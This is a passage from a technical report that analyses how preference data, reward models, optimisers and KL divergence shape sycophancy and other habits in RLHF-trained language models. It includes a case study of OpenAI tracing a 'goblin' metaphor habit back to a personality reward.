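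Matching policies on KL divergence can mislead too. Suppose the second preference model keeps the original scores but adds an arbitrary, much stronger reward for certain formatting, with a variance of 3. Formatting is unrelated to both agreement and quality. At 2.1 nats, the policy trained on this model agrees only 29% of the time, so it looks less sycophantic than the original policy. But most of its divergence comes from formatting, and its quality has improved only half as much. If the developer optimises it harder until its quality gain matches the original policy's, both agree 40% of the time.

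This conflict occurred in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. After the same number of passes through the data, some less accurate preference models had produced a higher true score than more accurate ones. At an equal true score, the more accurate models had usually moved the policy less from its starting point. The first comparison favours models that raise the true score quickly, and the second favours those that raise it with less KL divergence.

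Different algorithms also move the policy different distances. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), the KL divergence over the same period of training was about 0.43 for PPO, 0.78 for GRPO and 0.08 for DPO. PPO's stayed roughly constant because of its explicit penalty, while GRPO's kept growing, so the ratio between them depended on when they were measured. If GRPO's policy were more sycophantic at that point, the extra distance alone might explain it.

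The safest way to compare algorithms is to plot their whole curves of score against KL divergence, because a comparison at one arbitrary point could catch one algorithm before its peak and another after it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted these curves for PPO and a new algorithm by varying the penalty coefficient and recording the final scores. The two curves nearly coincided, and most of the differences looked like noise. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) did the same for algorithms that generate new answers during training and algorithms that learn from stored comparisons. Performance rose and then fell with KL divergence for both kinds, but the online algorithms reached higher peaks and generally did better at the same divergence.

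I would plot the rate of an unwanted behaviour, such as sycophancy, against KL divergence for each algorithm separately, and against independently measured quality for all the algorithms together. The second plot shows how much sycophancy comes with a given gain in helpfulness, which is usually what a developer wants to know. It requires a trustworthy judge of quality, since a judge biased towards agreement would count some of the sycophancy as quality.

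### Changing one factor at a time

The best-known attempt to separate the parts of preference training is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They started from the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the preference model and the prompts in turn. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, on which the base policy scored 56.8.

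| Factor changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Data: worst to best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm: DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Preference model: 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| PPO prompts: more mathematics and code | 62.8 → 62.4 |

Over five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. The larger preference model helped mainly on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Under best-of-16, the larger model had improved the base policy's result by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8, but most of that advantage disappeared under PPO. Changing the prompts did help with a narrow goal. With a 70-billion-parameter preference model and PPO prompts from the mathematics test's training set, accuracy on that test reached 62%, compared with 46% for the base policy.

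Ivison and colleagues rank data first, then algorithm, preference model and prompts. The ranking is useful to someone choosing among these options, but it partly reflects how widely they varied each factor. They tried 14 datasets, including some poor ones, and only two algorithms. The effects also depend on one another. Adding the mathematics and code prompts lowered the score by 0.4 points with Tülu 2 13B, but by 6.9 points when they repeated the recipe with a policy based on Llama 3 8B.

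The study measured quality but not sycophancy, answer length or variety. Its safety tests come closest to measuring an unwanted behaviour. After training on votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms differed by less than one point, so PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. A later analysis by Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters dislike refusals. The labels seem to have caused the drop in safety, and the algorithm affected its size. Ivison and colleagues did not match the runs on KL divergence, so DPO may also have optimised harder.

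Three later studies apply the same approach to unwanted behaviour, but none crossed a corrected score with a second optimiser at matched strengths. Blank and colleagues varied both the answers and the training objective, but they reported the reversed pairs only under DPO, so their results don't show whether every objective follows the direction of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the instructions to an AI judge, and Lamparth and colleagues changed a length penalty, but both trained only with GRPO.

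### When several signals are mixed

A commercial model may learn from several preference models, automatic checks and user ratings at once. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the separate scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the policy maximises

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

When each signal has a constant reward gap for some behaviour, the rule for log-odds becomes

log-odds after = log-odds before + η · (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …)

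At a fixed η, the signals' contributions add up to the total change in log-odds, so a developer can assign each signal a share of that change. But she can't divide the change between the score and η itself. Some shares may be negative, as when a primary signal limits sycophancy that another signal encourages.

The developer can estimate these gaps without retraining if she stores every signal's score for each sampled answer. For each signal, she compares the scores of answers to the same prompt that do and don't show the behaviour. To confirm the result, she retrains without the suspected signal.

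The confirmation can go wrong if the algorithm divides the total score by its standard deviation. Suppose signal A has a reward gap of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while signal B is independent of A and has no gap and a standard deviation of 2. Their sum has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the normalised gap is 0.22. Removing B raises it to 0.5. With a base rate of 20% and η = 3 on the normalised scores, agreement then rises from 33% to 53%. This happens only because B's variance no longer shrinks the normalised gap, but the developer might conclude that B had been suppressing sycophancy. Shuffling B's scores instead of removing them would keep the spread the same and avoid this mistake.

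Repeated data collection makes this harder, because the policy may have picked up the habit from a signal that the developers have since removed. They can search the current training data for traces. Yang and colleagues, for example, calculated a sycophancy measure for each dataset in the Tülu 3 mixture. Among the preference datasets, it averaged +0.024 for one set of instruction-following prompts and −0.018 for another. Developers can use such figures to choose which dataset to leave out first, but they have to train without that dataset to measure its effect.

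### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced a habit in a production system. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase looked harmless until GPT-5.4, when it became much larger.

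The first clue came from the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose at the time. The one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions included a request for playful language, which could explain part of the concentration but not why the words became more common from one model to the next.

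OpenAI then compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. This measures the reward gap between the two groups for each reward signal. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI also tracked the habit during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the Nerdy reward applied only with the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from that condition to the other. In this report's terms, a biased score caused the excess under the Nerdy instructions, and the spread to other conversations was an optimiser artefact, because no reward favoured the habit there.

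The investigation also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common, the model's answers become training examples, and the next model starts with the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the base policy had picked up the habit, so removing the reward could no longer get rid of it.

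OpenAI's account gives strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured the words, but weaker evidence of how much of the habit the reward caused. Answers with goblins may have scored well because they were more playful in other ways, like the keyword that happened to accompany better answers. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which answers with the words scored higher, and doesn't show how much higher. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons, an AI judge or written criteria, so outsiders can't tell rater bias from fitting error.

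The remedies don't show which source was responsible either. GPT-5.4 Thinking used the creature words less after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but that change removed the instructions encouraging the words and didn't alter the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of the data, but it reported no run with only one of these changes. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

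Researchers could separate the effects of the Nerdy reward and the fine-tuning data with four training runs from the same checkpoint, using the original and the filtered data, each with and without the reward. A fifth run, with the Nerdy reward's scores shuffled among the answers to each prompt, would show whether the words spread even when the reward no longer favours them. A small model would be enough for a first attempt, since researchers can count mentions of goblins without a judge.
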